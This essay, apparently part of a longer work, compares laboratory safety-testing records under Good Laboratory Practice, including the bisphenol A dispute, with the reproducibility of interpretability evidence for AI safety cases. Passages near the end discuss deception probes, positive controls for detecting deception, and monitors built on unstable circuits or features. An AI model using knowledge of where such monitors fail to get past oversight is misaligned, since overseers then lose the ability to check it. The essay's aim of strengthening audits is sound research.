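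FDA inspectors can check the unit's procedures and the dates of its inspections, but they do not routinely see the problems it found, because those records are exempt from FDA's general right to inspect and copy. The exemption presumably encourages the unit to be frank with management, but it leaves FDA with less information about how well the internal checks work.

The final report covers the methods, the statistical analysis, the conclusions and anything that might have affected the quality of the data. It includes a signed and dated report from each scientist involved, which would have made it harder for IBT to remove a pathologist's findings from the TCC report. The study director signs and dates the whole report. IBT had rewritten its TCC report in 1976 and left the 1974 date on it. Under Good Laboratory Practice, any later correction has to be a separate signed amendment that identifies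 the change and gives the reason.

Finally, the laboratory archives the protocol, the raw data, the report, and specimens such as tissue slides. One named person is responsible for the archive, only authorised staff may enter it, and the contents must be indexed so that people can find them quickly. If the laboratory closes, the records go to the manufacturer. The laboratory can discard the records two years after FDA approves the sweetener or five years after the manufacturer submits the study, whichever comes first, even though people may go on eating the product for decades.

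### Checking the study afterwards

These requirements are meant to let someone who was not there work out from the records what happened. This purpose appears in the definition of raw data, which covers whatever is "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report".

Suppose the sweetener report states that rat 214, in the high-dose group, died in week 71 with a liver tumour. An auditor can look up the rat's weights, each with a date and initials, and see whether they stop in week 71. If they continue until week 80, the auditor has found the kind of contradiction that Gross found at IBT. The autopsy notes should mention the liver, and the archive should contain a slide of the tumour for another pathologist to examine. Other records show which batch of sweetener was used, how much of it was in the feed, and when the quality assurance unit inspected the study.

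A determined laboratory could still forge these records, but it would have to make several sets agree, with dates across two years and the initials of many people, some of whom might refuse. That would be harder than inventing a single list after the study was over, as Smith did.

FDA started a programme of laboratory inspections in 1976. It combines routine visits every two years with audits that compare final reports with the underlying data. A laboratory must let inspectors in and let them copy its records. If it refuses, FDA will not consider the study in support of an application, although the manufacturer must still submit the results. FDA told companies in 1979 that whoever submits the application, rather than the laboratory, is ultimately responsible for the study's quality and integrity.

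The most severe penalty is disqualification. FDA has to show that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that a lesser measure, such as a warning or the rejection of individual studies, has not worked or probably would not. The laboratory can ask for a hearing first. After disqualification, FDA may presume that any study by the laboratory is unacceptable, even one done before the decision, and require the manufacturer relying on it to show that the problems did not affect it. EPA eventually treated IBT's work in much the same way. From April 1982, it assumed that manufacturers had to replace every invalid IBT study unless they convinced the agency otherwise.

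## What did Good Laboratory Practice achieve, and what does it not guarantee?

Nobody has measured how much GLP improved safety testing. That would require comparable studies done with and without the rules, and an independent way to tell which results were correct. The evidence instead consists of inspection results, estimates of money saved, and cases in which laboratories cheated or scientists disagreed about what a GLP study had shown.

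### What inspectors found

By the end of its 1982 financial year, FDA had evaluated the reports of 710 laboratory inspections. In 72 per cent of them, inspectors found few or no substantial departures from the rules. In another 23 per cent, they found departures that the laboratory could correct voluntarily. In 28 reports, about 4 per cent, they found major departures that the laboratory had to correct by a deadline. FDA concluded that its inspection programme had met its objectives and that laboratories had made "excellent progress".

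Progress is hard to judge because FDA had no earlier figure for comparison. The agency acknowledged in 1984 that when it proposed the rules, it had lacked complete information about how severe and widespread the problems were. Its percentages also cover the whole period since 1976, so they combine inspections from before and after the rules took effect in 1979. They make it unlikely that many laboratories were in IBT's condition by 1982. But they measure compliance, and a laboratory can follow every procedure in a study that would never have detected the hazard.

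FDA took the results as a reason to relax the rules. An internal team recommended changing 36 provisions, and the agency estimated that its proposals would save laboratories and manufacturers about $25 million a year, roughly half of it from lighter quality assurance. The estimate gives some idea of what compliance cost, but it covers only the parts FDA wanted to drop. FDA received 33 comments, 19 of them from manufacturers, and most supported the changes. It adopted the lighter rules in 1987 but kept the study director's duty to make sure data are verified, which it had proposed to delete.

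One of the deleted rules had required the protocol to justify the choice of test system, such as the species and strain of animal. FDA agreed that a proper test system was essential, but called the choice "a scientific consideration that need not be stated in the protocol". Twenty years later, the choice of rats and mice was central to a long dispute over whether regulators should trust GLP studies more than others.

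In 2016, FDA moved in the other direction and proposed that laboratories should have to run a "complete quality system".

### The savings from shared data

The best-documented benefit of GLP is economic. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that the organisation's chemical safety programme, which includes the Mutual Acceptance of Data, saves governments and industry a net €309.5 million a year. Two thirds of the net savings come from pesticides, and the calculation is simple enough to check.

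Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year. The tests for each cost about €21.5 million, and companies sell each one in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. With mutual acceptance, they pay for one set of tests. Without it, the OECD assumes, regulators in each additional region would reject 35 per cent of the data, and companies would have to repeat those tests:

11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 additional regions × 0.35 ≈ €207 million a year

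The 35 per cent is an estimate, based on surveys of the companies, of the share of data regulators would reject if the system did not exist. The OECD considers it conservative. If regulators would reject only 10 per cent, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million. No one can separate GLP's share of the savings from that of the common test methods, because regulators accept the data only if a laboratory has used both. The OECD's earlier estimates of the savings, adjusted for inflation, were €90 million in 1998 and €177 million in 2010. The latest estimate is higher partly because it covers more of the programme's work.

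The programme also spares about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Both kinds of saving come from not repeating studies. When several countries each demanded their own rat study, the duplication was wasteful, but it could expose a mistake in the first one. If they all accept one poorly designed study instead, they all rely on the same mistake.

### Fraud under GLP

Laboratories have continued to commit fraud since the rules took effect. Craven Laboratories in Texas measured pesticide residues on crops for many manufacturers. In the early 1990s, investigators found that it had falsified results, and a federal court later sentenced its owner, Don Craven, to prison. The case was only partly a failure of GLP, because EPA did not extend its rules to residue tests until 1989.

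LPT, a contract laboratory in Hamburg, worked under GLP. In 2019, an animal welfare campaigner who had taken a job there released film of mistreated animals, and former employees alleged that the laboratory had also falsified study results. These allegations do not prove falsification, but they came from people who had worked there, not from a GLP inspection.

The FDA has faced the problem again with medical devices. In February 2024, it warned manufacturers that it was receiving more test data that outside laboratories had fabricated or copied from other submissions. In 2025, it announced that it would reject all study data from two Chinese testing laboratories until they addressed its concerns.

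These cases show that fraud can happen under GLP, but not whether GLP made it rarer. That would require knowing how many studies laboratories falsified before and after the rules, including those nobody caught. The main argument that GLP deters fraud is therefore that its records are harder to forge.

### The bisphenol A dispute

Honest laboratories can also produce misleading results, and the dispute over bisphenol A (BPA) is about whether GLP does anything to prevent this. Manufacturers use BPA in hard plastics and food-can linings, and small amounts get into food. BPA weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen, and scientists disagree about whether the tiny doses people swallow can harm development, particularly before birth.

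In 2006, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judged that BPA was safe at the levels people were exposed to, and FDA reached the same conclusion in a 2008 draft. Both agencies gave special weight to industry-funded GLP studies, above all two from RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina. One study followed rats through three generations and the other followed mice through two. Neither found harm to reproduction or development at low doses.

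In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008), Myers, vom Saal and 34 colleagues objected that the agencies had set aside hundreds of studies by academic and government scientists that reported harm at very low doses, mainly because those studies did not follow GLP. They argued that this confused good records with good science. GLP specifies nothing about the quality of a study's design, the skill of the technicians, the sensitivity of the tests or whether the methods are up to date.

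Rochelle Tyl, who had directed the RTI studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009). Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, had paid for Tyl's research. Some of the critics had produced the low-dose findings that the agencies discounted. One of these critics was Frederick vom Saal, whose laboratory had reported in 1997 that small doses of BPA before birth enlarged the prostates of male mice.

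### The argument about positive controls

A positive control is a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect being studied. If these animals do not respond, the experiment was unable to detect the effect, and a negative result for the chemical under test is not evidence that the chemical lacks it. In two industry-funded studies from 1999, the positive control animals received DES, a synthetic oestrogen, which had no effect on any outcome. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program refused to use either study.

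In Tyl's mouse study, the positive control did work. Myers and colleagues objected that it had worked only at a very high dose, and their reasoning goes as follows (all doses are per kilogram of body weight per day):

1. The mice responded to oestradiol, a natural oestrogen, at about 100 to 200 micrograms.
2. When BPA acts through the main oestrogen receptor in the cell nucleus, it is typically about 1,000 times weaker than oestradiol or similar drugs. In one earlier experiment, for example, 0.02 micrograms of DES brought on early puberty in mice, and 20 micrograms of BPA had the same effect.
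3. Multiplying the two figures suggests that Tyl's mice would respond to BPA only at around 100 to 200 milligrams. Myers and colleagues allow for a lower threshold, of between 10 and 100 milligrams.
4. The low doses in the study ran from 0.003 to 5 milligrams. Tyl would therefore have found nothing at those doses even if BPA harmed more sensitive animals.

The objection to the rat study is similar. Myers and colleagues cite evidence that this strain needs at least 50 micrograms of ethinylestradiol, the oestrogen in contraceptive pills, to show the relevant effects, which is more than 100 times the dose women take. The laboratory complied fully with GLP and still chose an insensitive rat. Since 1987, FDA's version of the rules had not required laboratories to justify that choice in the protocol.

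Tyl answers that the dose in the mouse study was not the lowest that worked. The laboratory had first tested oestradiol over a wide range of doses and chosen the one that produced the fullest set of effects. Young females had heavier uteruses at a tenth of that dose, roughly 10 micrograms. This is a good reply to the first step, but it does not fully defend the result, because the same factor of 1,000 would put the threshold for BPA at about 10 milligrams, still above the low doses in the study.

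The factor itself is open to question. Tyl points out that none of the experiments the critics cited had given animals oestradiol by mouth. Hormones are often much less potent when swallowed than when injected, so a high dose in feed does not prove that the mice were insensitive. People take in nearly all their BPA by mouth, and the gut and liver inactivate more than 95 per cent of it before it reaches the general circulation. That would explain why low doses had no effect in feeding studies, even if they had effects when researchers injected or implanted them.

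Tyl also argues that this type of study does not need a positive control each time, because several laboratories have already tested the standard method on chemicals with known effects. That earlier work shows the method can succeed, but not that one laboratory's animals were responding normally in a particular year, which is what the critics doubted.

It is unclear whether the positive control in the two 1999 studies should have produced an effect. According to Tyl, vom Saal had recommended the dose of DES that was used, and nobody had ever replicated the finding that such a low oral dose affects the prostate. If that finding was wrong, the control group should have shown no effect, and the experiments may have been sound. A positive control can only test an experiment if scientists already agree on what result the control should produce.

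### Replication, prostates and the age of the mice

Myers and colleagues described the academic findings as independently replicated, but Tyl disputes this. The two 1999 studies were larger attempts to reproduce vom Saal's prostate result, which came from groups of six or seven males, and neither succeeded. A GLP study funded by the Japanese health ministry gave rats between 0.2 and 200 micrograms of BPA, included tests of behaviour, and found no effects. Because a government ministry funded that study, it is hard to attribute the negative findings to industry money alone.

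Tyl regards most of the academic studies as exploratory. They often used few animals, injected the chemical, or measured early changes in cells without following the animals to see if they became ill. The critics regard those early changes as the harm that older methods miss. Tyl's studies relied mainly on organ weights, ordinary microscopy and developmental milestones, which Myers and colleagues say were established procedures by the 1950s. They say more sensitive staining and genetic methods had repeatedly revealed damage in breast tissue that ordinary microscopy missed.

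One of their complaints is that the prostates of the untreated mice in Tyl's BPA study weighed more than 70 milligrams on average, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, which suggested that technicians had weighed other tissue as well. Tyl attributes the difference to age, says that microscope slides showed no extra tissue, and describes the weights as well within the published range. The last claim is weak, because the only average above 59 milligrams in Tyl's table of results from elsewhere comes from mice of a different strain that were 77 weeks old.

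The age of Tyl's mice was itself uncertain. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues reported in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009) that the published study gave it as about 14 weeks, but that Tyl had told one official hearing it was six months and another that it was five. Tyl's reply gave 16 weeks, which was later corrected to between 16 and 19. Complete records should settle such a question, and here they apparently did in the end, but they did not prevent the published paper from giving the wrong age.

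### GLP compared with peer review

The dispute soon widened to which checks deserve more trust. Myers and colleagues argue that publicly funded research goes through three checks that GLP lacks: experts assess the method before awarding a grant, other experts review the paper before publication, and independent laboratories then try to repeat the result. They see GLP as a substitute for this scrutiny, meant for companies whose work would never face it.

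*Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009) gave the industry's answer. All five authors worked for trade associations, in chemicals, pesticides, oil, detergents and groceries. They point out that a journal's reviewers read only a summary of a study, whereas a regulator can examine a GLP study's laboratory notebooks, redo the calculations from the raw data and audit the study. A regulator that doubts a study's conclusion can therefore reach its own.

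In *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich (2012) describe journal peer review as a way to choose articles worth discussing, with standards that vary between journals and editors. All three are consultants, two of them at toxicology or regulatory consulting firms. Peer review also favours positive findings, so studies that find no effect are underrepresented. Even reviewers with a checklist can make mistakes. In one exercise, all the outside reviewers believed that a study had measured the temperature, when it had reported only the chamber's setting.

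McCarty and colleagues also object that critics tend to confuse GLP with the official test guidelines. They argue that the guidelines are at fault if the measurements are out of date, and that a laboratory could apply GLP to the newest methods. This is fair, but it supports the critics' main point, because it means that readers cannot tell from a study's GLP status whether its method was suitable.

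Peer review doesn't stop fraud either. Tyl counts more than 30 documented cases of manipulated or fraudulent data in three years of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. One paper in *Science* reported that hormone-disrupting chemicals were far more potent in combination. It was withdrawn after other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and officials later found that the data were fabricated. Replication exposed the fraud, as Myers and colleagues would expect, but only after the paper had influenced policy.

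By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Myers and colleagues did not want to abolish GLP for industry studies, and Becker and colleagues agreed that it should not be the only criterion for using a study. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010) added in *Good Laboratory Practices* that researchers should disclose their funding and make their data more freely available. The two sides still disagreed about whether following GLP should give a study more weight.

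A GLP study probably deserves more weight as evidence that the laboratory did what it reported, but that is a poor reason to give it more weight on whether BPA is safe if its animals or measurements were too insensitive to detect harm.

### How GLP became a shortcut for quality

Regulators who assess a chemical may face hundreds of studies and need a quick way to sort them. In 1997, Klimisch and two colleagues at the chemical company BASF proposed four categories: reliable without restriction, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable, for reports with too little detail to judge. Conrad and Becker (2010), in *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, call this the most widely used system of its kind. Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, and Conrad had worked there before.

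The top category is for studies that follow an accepted test guideline or something close to it, preferably under GLP. An academic study with a new method will usually fall into the second category at best, even if the method is more sensitive. When an assessor gives most weight to the top category, GLP in effect becomes a measure of quality, whether or not anyone decided it should.

The BASF paper did distinguish reliability from relevance (whether a study suits the question) and adequacy (whether it is useful for the decision). The shortcut arises when assessors stop after judging reliability, which is tempting because reliability is the easiest of the three to score. A reader can check for a GLP statement in a minute, but needs to know a good deal of biology to judge whether a strain of rat responds to oestrogen.

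McCarty and colleagues propose that assessors first define the decision they have to make, then decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and only then score the studies. Good records might matter most for a decision that may require reanalysis of the data, while the most sensitive technique might matter most for another. Fixing the weights in advance also makes it harder for assessors to choose weights that favour a particular study.

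### CLARITY-BPA and EFSA's reassessment

American agencies tried to settle the BPA dispute with a joint experiment. CLARITY-BPA, which began in 2012, combined a two-year GLP study at an FDA laboratory with the work of 14 academic groups. The groups used their own methods to examine animals or tissue from the same experiment, without knowing each animal's dose. Sharing one experiment removed many of the usual explanations for conflicting results, such as differences in feed, dosing or animal supply.

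In the GLP part of the study, rats received between 2.5 and 25,000 micrograms of BPA per kilogram a day. The positive control, ethinylestradiol, produced clear effects at 0.5 micrograms, a much smaller dose of oestrogen than critics had thought rats of this general type could respond to. In 2018, the National Toxicology Program reported that BPA had caused only minimal effects distinguishable from the normal variation between animals. FDA said the findings supported its view that existing uses were safe.

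Several academic groups reported effects at the lowest dose, including changes in the brain and the reproductive organs. At that dose, the GLP study also found an increase in breast tumours among rats that had received BPA only early in life, but it did not find the same increase at higher doses. Many toxicologists treat such a pattern as a sign of chance because they expect a poison to do more harm at higher doses, but many hormone researchers do not, because a hormone can have one effect at a low dose and the opposite at a high one. Complete records could not resolve that disagreement, since both sides accepted that the tumours were there.

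In April 2023, EFSA cut the amount of BPA that it considers safe to consume every day from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a factor of 20,000. It concluded that many people in Europe were exceeding the new limit. The decisive evidence came from an academic study that found an increase in a type of immune cell in young mice. The GLP studies at the centre of the earlier dispute had not tested for this effect.

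The reassessment supports the critics' general claim that a regulator can miss a possible hazard by concentrating on standard studies, but it doesn't show that they were right about prostates. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment objected that EFSA had not shown that the change in immune cells leads to disease, and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. Tyl had made the same point earlier about following early changes through to illness. The European Union still adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food in December 2024.

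### What the records secure

Supporters of GLP have clearly stated its limits. Henry and Conrad (2007), in *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, wrote for the American Chemistry Council that following GLP does not in itself ensure that a result is reproducible or correctly interpreted. They say it does give reviewers a high degree of confidence that the researchers followed their protocol, took the measurements they claimed to have taken, and reported the results accurately. Given the frauds since 1979, reviewers' confidence in even these points should depend on whether somebody checks them.

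Accurate records can be valuable even when the original interpretation is wrong. McCarty and colleagues describe a study in which male rats on a high dose of the weedkiller atrazine developed breast tumours. A scientific panel advising the EPA later reanalysed the data and found that age explained the tumours better than atrazine did, because the rats with tumours had lived significantly longer than the untreated ones. The panel could do this only because the laboratory had kept the raw data and made it available.

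The original scientists had followed the same rules and missed the explanation. GLP preserves the material for a second opinion but does not require anyone to seek one. The FDA similarly decided in 1987 that a pathologist's working notes do not count as raw data. Another pathologist can repeat the diagnosis from the archived slides but may not be able to see how the first one reached it.

GLP also creates accountability through required signatures and the threat of disqualification. But nobody who signs has to certify that the study addressed a useful question or that its test was sensitive enough to answer it.

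Similar rules for interpretability would let a reviewer confirm that a developer had run its deception probe as described. The reviewer would also need a positive control, a test of the probe on known examples of deception, to learn whether it could have detected deception. The dispute over Tyl's mice suggests that those examples should be about as subtle as the deception the developer is worried about.

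## Would a second analyst reach the same interpretability finding?

Interpretability researchers can disagree about how a network works even when they can run the same network as often as they like and inspect every number in it. They disagreed, for example, about a tiny network that only combines permutations. The scientists who argued about BPA, by contrast, could attribute part of their disagreement to differences in animals, feed and doses.

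A permutation is a way of reordering a list. A list of five items has 120 permutations, and applying two in a row has the same effect as applying some single permutation. These permutations form a group, and combining two of them this way is called multiplication. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and must output their product.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does this with matrices, which are grids of numbers. On their account, it stores a matrix ρ for each permutation, multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

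tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

where "tr" means the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the matrices then cancel out. Scores of this form accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers deleted the part of the activations that corresponded to the main matrix product, the network did worse than random guessing.

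Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. Nearly every neuron reacted to sets of permutations called cosets, such as the 24 permutations that put item 1 in position 5. Each of these neurons activates when the product is not in its set, and enough of them together rule out every answer but one.

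Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For instance, the outputs would follow the matrix formula even if the network were only counting the cosets that two permutations share. They looked for the matrix multiplication itself and found it only in a simple case where the matrix is a single number.

Chughtai and colleagues measured how well the weights and activations fitted patterns derived from matrices, while Stander and colleagues measured how little a neuron's value varied within a coset. A neuron can do well on both measures. To test its account, each team also removed the parts that account treated as important, so both could show that performance collapsed without them.

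In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked for a common scale for judging explanations. They built the idealised network that an explanation describes and calculated, for each pair of inputs, the margin by which the right answer scores above the next-highest answer. They then calculated the largest possible gap between the idealised network's outputs and the real network's. If the margin exceeds the gap, the real network must get that pair right. The share of pairs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network, and a complete explanation should give a minimum close to the network's actual accuracy.

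The 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained all had a true accuracy of about 100 per cent. The coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for all of them. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, since it leaves the multiplication step unexplained. A new account that combines features of both guaranteed nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly without explaining how the neurons work together. They add that a guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, because a partly correct explanation can also fail to yield a proof.

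The dispute took three teams about twenty months to sort out, even though the network had only 14,400 possible inputs. A company deciding whether to release a language model will have much less time per question. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the dispute as a reason to develop auditing guidelines.

### One language model, 15,840 analyses

Those teams differed in their ideas about the network as well as in their methods. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much analysts would disagree if they used the same software on the same model and only their settings differed. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale supposed that a provider would derive this description from a circuit, and tested whether another competent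 analyst would file the same one.

The model was GPT-2 small, released in 2019, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale identified seven choices that an analyst has to make, took the options for each from published software, and ran the combinations. A fixed program then described each circuit by its main location in the model and its size, for example "early layers, distributed". Mahale published the plan, including the thresholds for success, before starting the main run.

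The plan covered 18,480 combinations, but one method of ranking connections crashed on the software's standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a statement.

Mahale summarises the disagreement with two numbers. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements. If *n_c* of *N* analyses give statement *c*, then

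flip rate = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

The modal share is the proportion of analyses that give the most common statement. Suppose six of ten analyses give "early layers" and four give "late layers". The modal share is then 0.6. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, 6 × 5 = 30 agree on "early" and 4 × 3 = 12 agree on "late". The flip rate, which is the proportion of pairs that disagree, is therefore 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53.

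On GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent and the modal share was 41.1 per cent. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, with 28.5 per cent, placed it in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory descriptions of the same model. The circuits behind the statements also differed, with the median pair sharing 4 per cent of their combined connections.

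Making everyone agree on one setting helped only a little:

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Flip rate if everyone chooses alike |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit's success at reproducing the behaviour | 59.4% |
| Ablation | What to put in place of activations outside the circuit | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | What quantity to use when ranking connections | 70.2% |
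| Threshold | How strict a cut-off to use when setting the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter a prompt to create a comparison | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | How to word the prompts | 72.3% |
| Seed | Which prompts the program samples | 73.1% |

An analyst who reran the study with new seeds and nothing else changed would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

Circuit size had a larger effect than any of these choices. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent. Even then, analysts would disagree in more than a quarter of pairs about which part of the model was responsible.

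With size held fixed and the full statement in use, random circuits did worse than discovered ones, with a flip rate of 42 per cent compared with 27 per cent. The method therefore does pick up something about the model. Without fixed sizes, the rate was 73 per cent for discovered circuits and 68 per cent for random ones. This reversal is an artefact, because a random circuit of 1,000 connections or more touches every part of the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement.

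The disagreement would be harmless if the circuits were different ways of doing the same computation. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, hardly more than expected from two unrelated circuits with the same success rates.

### How far to trust the 73 per cent

Mahale's figure treats every combination of published settings as equally defensible, but some of the resulting circuits were poor. About a third of the circuits that produced a statement had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size got barely half the sentences right. A careful reviewer would probably reject them before comparing their statements. One evaluation metric also accounted for 52 per cent of the surviving analyses, because analyses using it almost never failed the threshold, while those using another metric failed 78 per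 cent of the time. A different mix of settings would have given a different flip rate.

The study also has only one author and tests one task on one small, old model. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The result shows that disagreement on this scale can happen with standard tools, but it does not provide a flip rate for anyone else's finding.

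Mahale proposes that providers list the analyses that a competent person could defend and run them. A provider would file a statement only if the statement's modal share, the share of analyses that give the most common answer, is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of dissent. The statement about GPT-2 small met none of the plan's three thresholds, which were 95, 90 and 80 per cent agreement. Even its vaguest version, with two possible answers, reached only 73 per cent.

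An advantage of this criterion is that the regulator need not decide which analysis is correct. Its weakness is that a provider can raise the modal share by listing only similar analyses. The loosest tolerance also allows considerable disagreement. If eight of ten analyses agree and the other two share a rival statement, the finding passes, even though two analysts picked at random would disagree 36 per cent of the time.

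Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar instability using a different method. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and looked for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the smaller GPT-2, so they may be even less stable in much larger models.

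Some of this is noise that better methods can reduce. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed the formula for ranking connections and obtained circuits that were at least as stable under resampling, and often more stable, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They also found disagreement that a better formula would not remove. When they gave GPT-2 small the same grammar task in differently worded templates, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. The model itself seems to work differently depending on the wording, so two analysts using different prompts could both be right. A safety case that cites "the circuit for refusal" would need to specify which prompts the claim covers.

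### When several explanations fit

Better estimates would not help if several explanations fit the model about equally well. In a comparison by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same task in the same model. The overlap score implies that the circuits shared only three connections. One circuit disagreed with the full model on 19 per cent of inputs and the other on 20 per cent, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer either.

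Researchers call this problem non-identifiability when several incompatible explanations meet the standard of evidence equally well, no matter how much data there is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed it in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A programmer could write this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both versions always give the same answer, through different intermediate steps.

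The team searched for circuits that could do the task alone and found 85 that did it perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places.

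The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but not to one. These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. The paper puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale.

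Whether it matters that a second analyst could reach a different finding depends on what the developer wants to claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only one that fits. If a probe reliably predicts refusals, a monitor can use it whatever the mechanism is. But if a developer claims to have found and disabled the circuit that produces a dangerous behaviour, a second circuit that can produce the same behaviour would defeat that claim.

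### Features that change between training runs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a related problem: the features they learn can depend on the seed that determines the random numbers training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and paired off the most similar features. A feature counted as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

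Paulo and Belrose found that 42 per cent of features were shared between runs for Pythia 160M and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, though the Llama SAE also had a dictionary four times as large. Dictionary size alone affects the overlap. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that matches between seeds fell from 92 per cent in a dictionary of 512 features to 54 per cent in one of 32,768. Many of the unshared features in Paulo and Belrose's study had clear, accurate labels, so an analyst could not tell by looking at a feature whether it was shared. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

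Later work suggests this is less serious for common features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in hardly any. The stable ones carried most of the information the model needed to predict the next word. The unstable ones were active less than half as often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

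A safety case may depend on rare features. Grosse's 2024 sketch, for instance, relies on a list of features that should almost never be active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that rare or context-specific features vary substantially between seeds, and recommends that researchers report stability alongside the usual measures of SAE quality. A feature for harmful intent might appear in one SAE but not in another. If a developer trained only one SAE, a reviewer could not tell whether another seed would have produced a different list of concerning features.

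Developers can make SAEs more consistent. *Position* (2025), which argues that consistency should be a standard test of SAEs, reports a consistency score of about 0.80 with a suitable design and training. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a constraint on the weights that improves consistency without making the SAE worse at rebuilding activations. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. This SAE was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

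All of these models are far smaller than the models developers now write safety cases for. The studies also concern circuits and SAE features, whereas the main interpretability evidence in Anthropic's risk update was a steering experiment. The update does not report whether another analyst's choice of vectors, layers and steering strength would have given the same result.

### What a fixed procedure would settle

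One remedy is for a standards body to prescribe a single procedure. If it fixed all seven of Mahale's choices, including the seed, every analyst would file the same statement and the flip rate would be zero. Developers could no longer try several settings and report the most reassuring result, and reviewers could compare models.

But the procedure could produce the same wrong answer every time. For example, Mahale's random circuits with 1,000 or more connections all yielded the same statement, although nobody had selected them for relevance to the task. Discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections yielded different statements in more than half of pairs, so a regulator who looked only at agreement would have preferred the random circuits at those sizes.

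A shared setting can also create agreement that researchers mistake for a discovery. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Other researchers had reported that features in neighbouring layers of those models matched well. Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

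Prescribed experiments can have the same weakness. Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions such as swapping the network's two sets of input weights, which cut its accuracy from almost 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be true, and the results again appeared to support it. If a standard had required those interventions, every analyst could have followed it correctly and accepted the wrong explanation.

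A developer can get the benefits of a fixed procedure by choosing its main analysis before seeing any results, then running other defensible analyses and reporting how many agree. Where the analyses conflict, they may still support a more modest claim. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features changed from run to run but together covered much the same region of the model's activations each time. A monitor that tracked the whole region might be more repeatable than one that tracked a single feature, though its developer would still have to show that activity in the region was related to harm.

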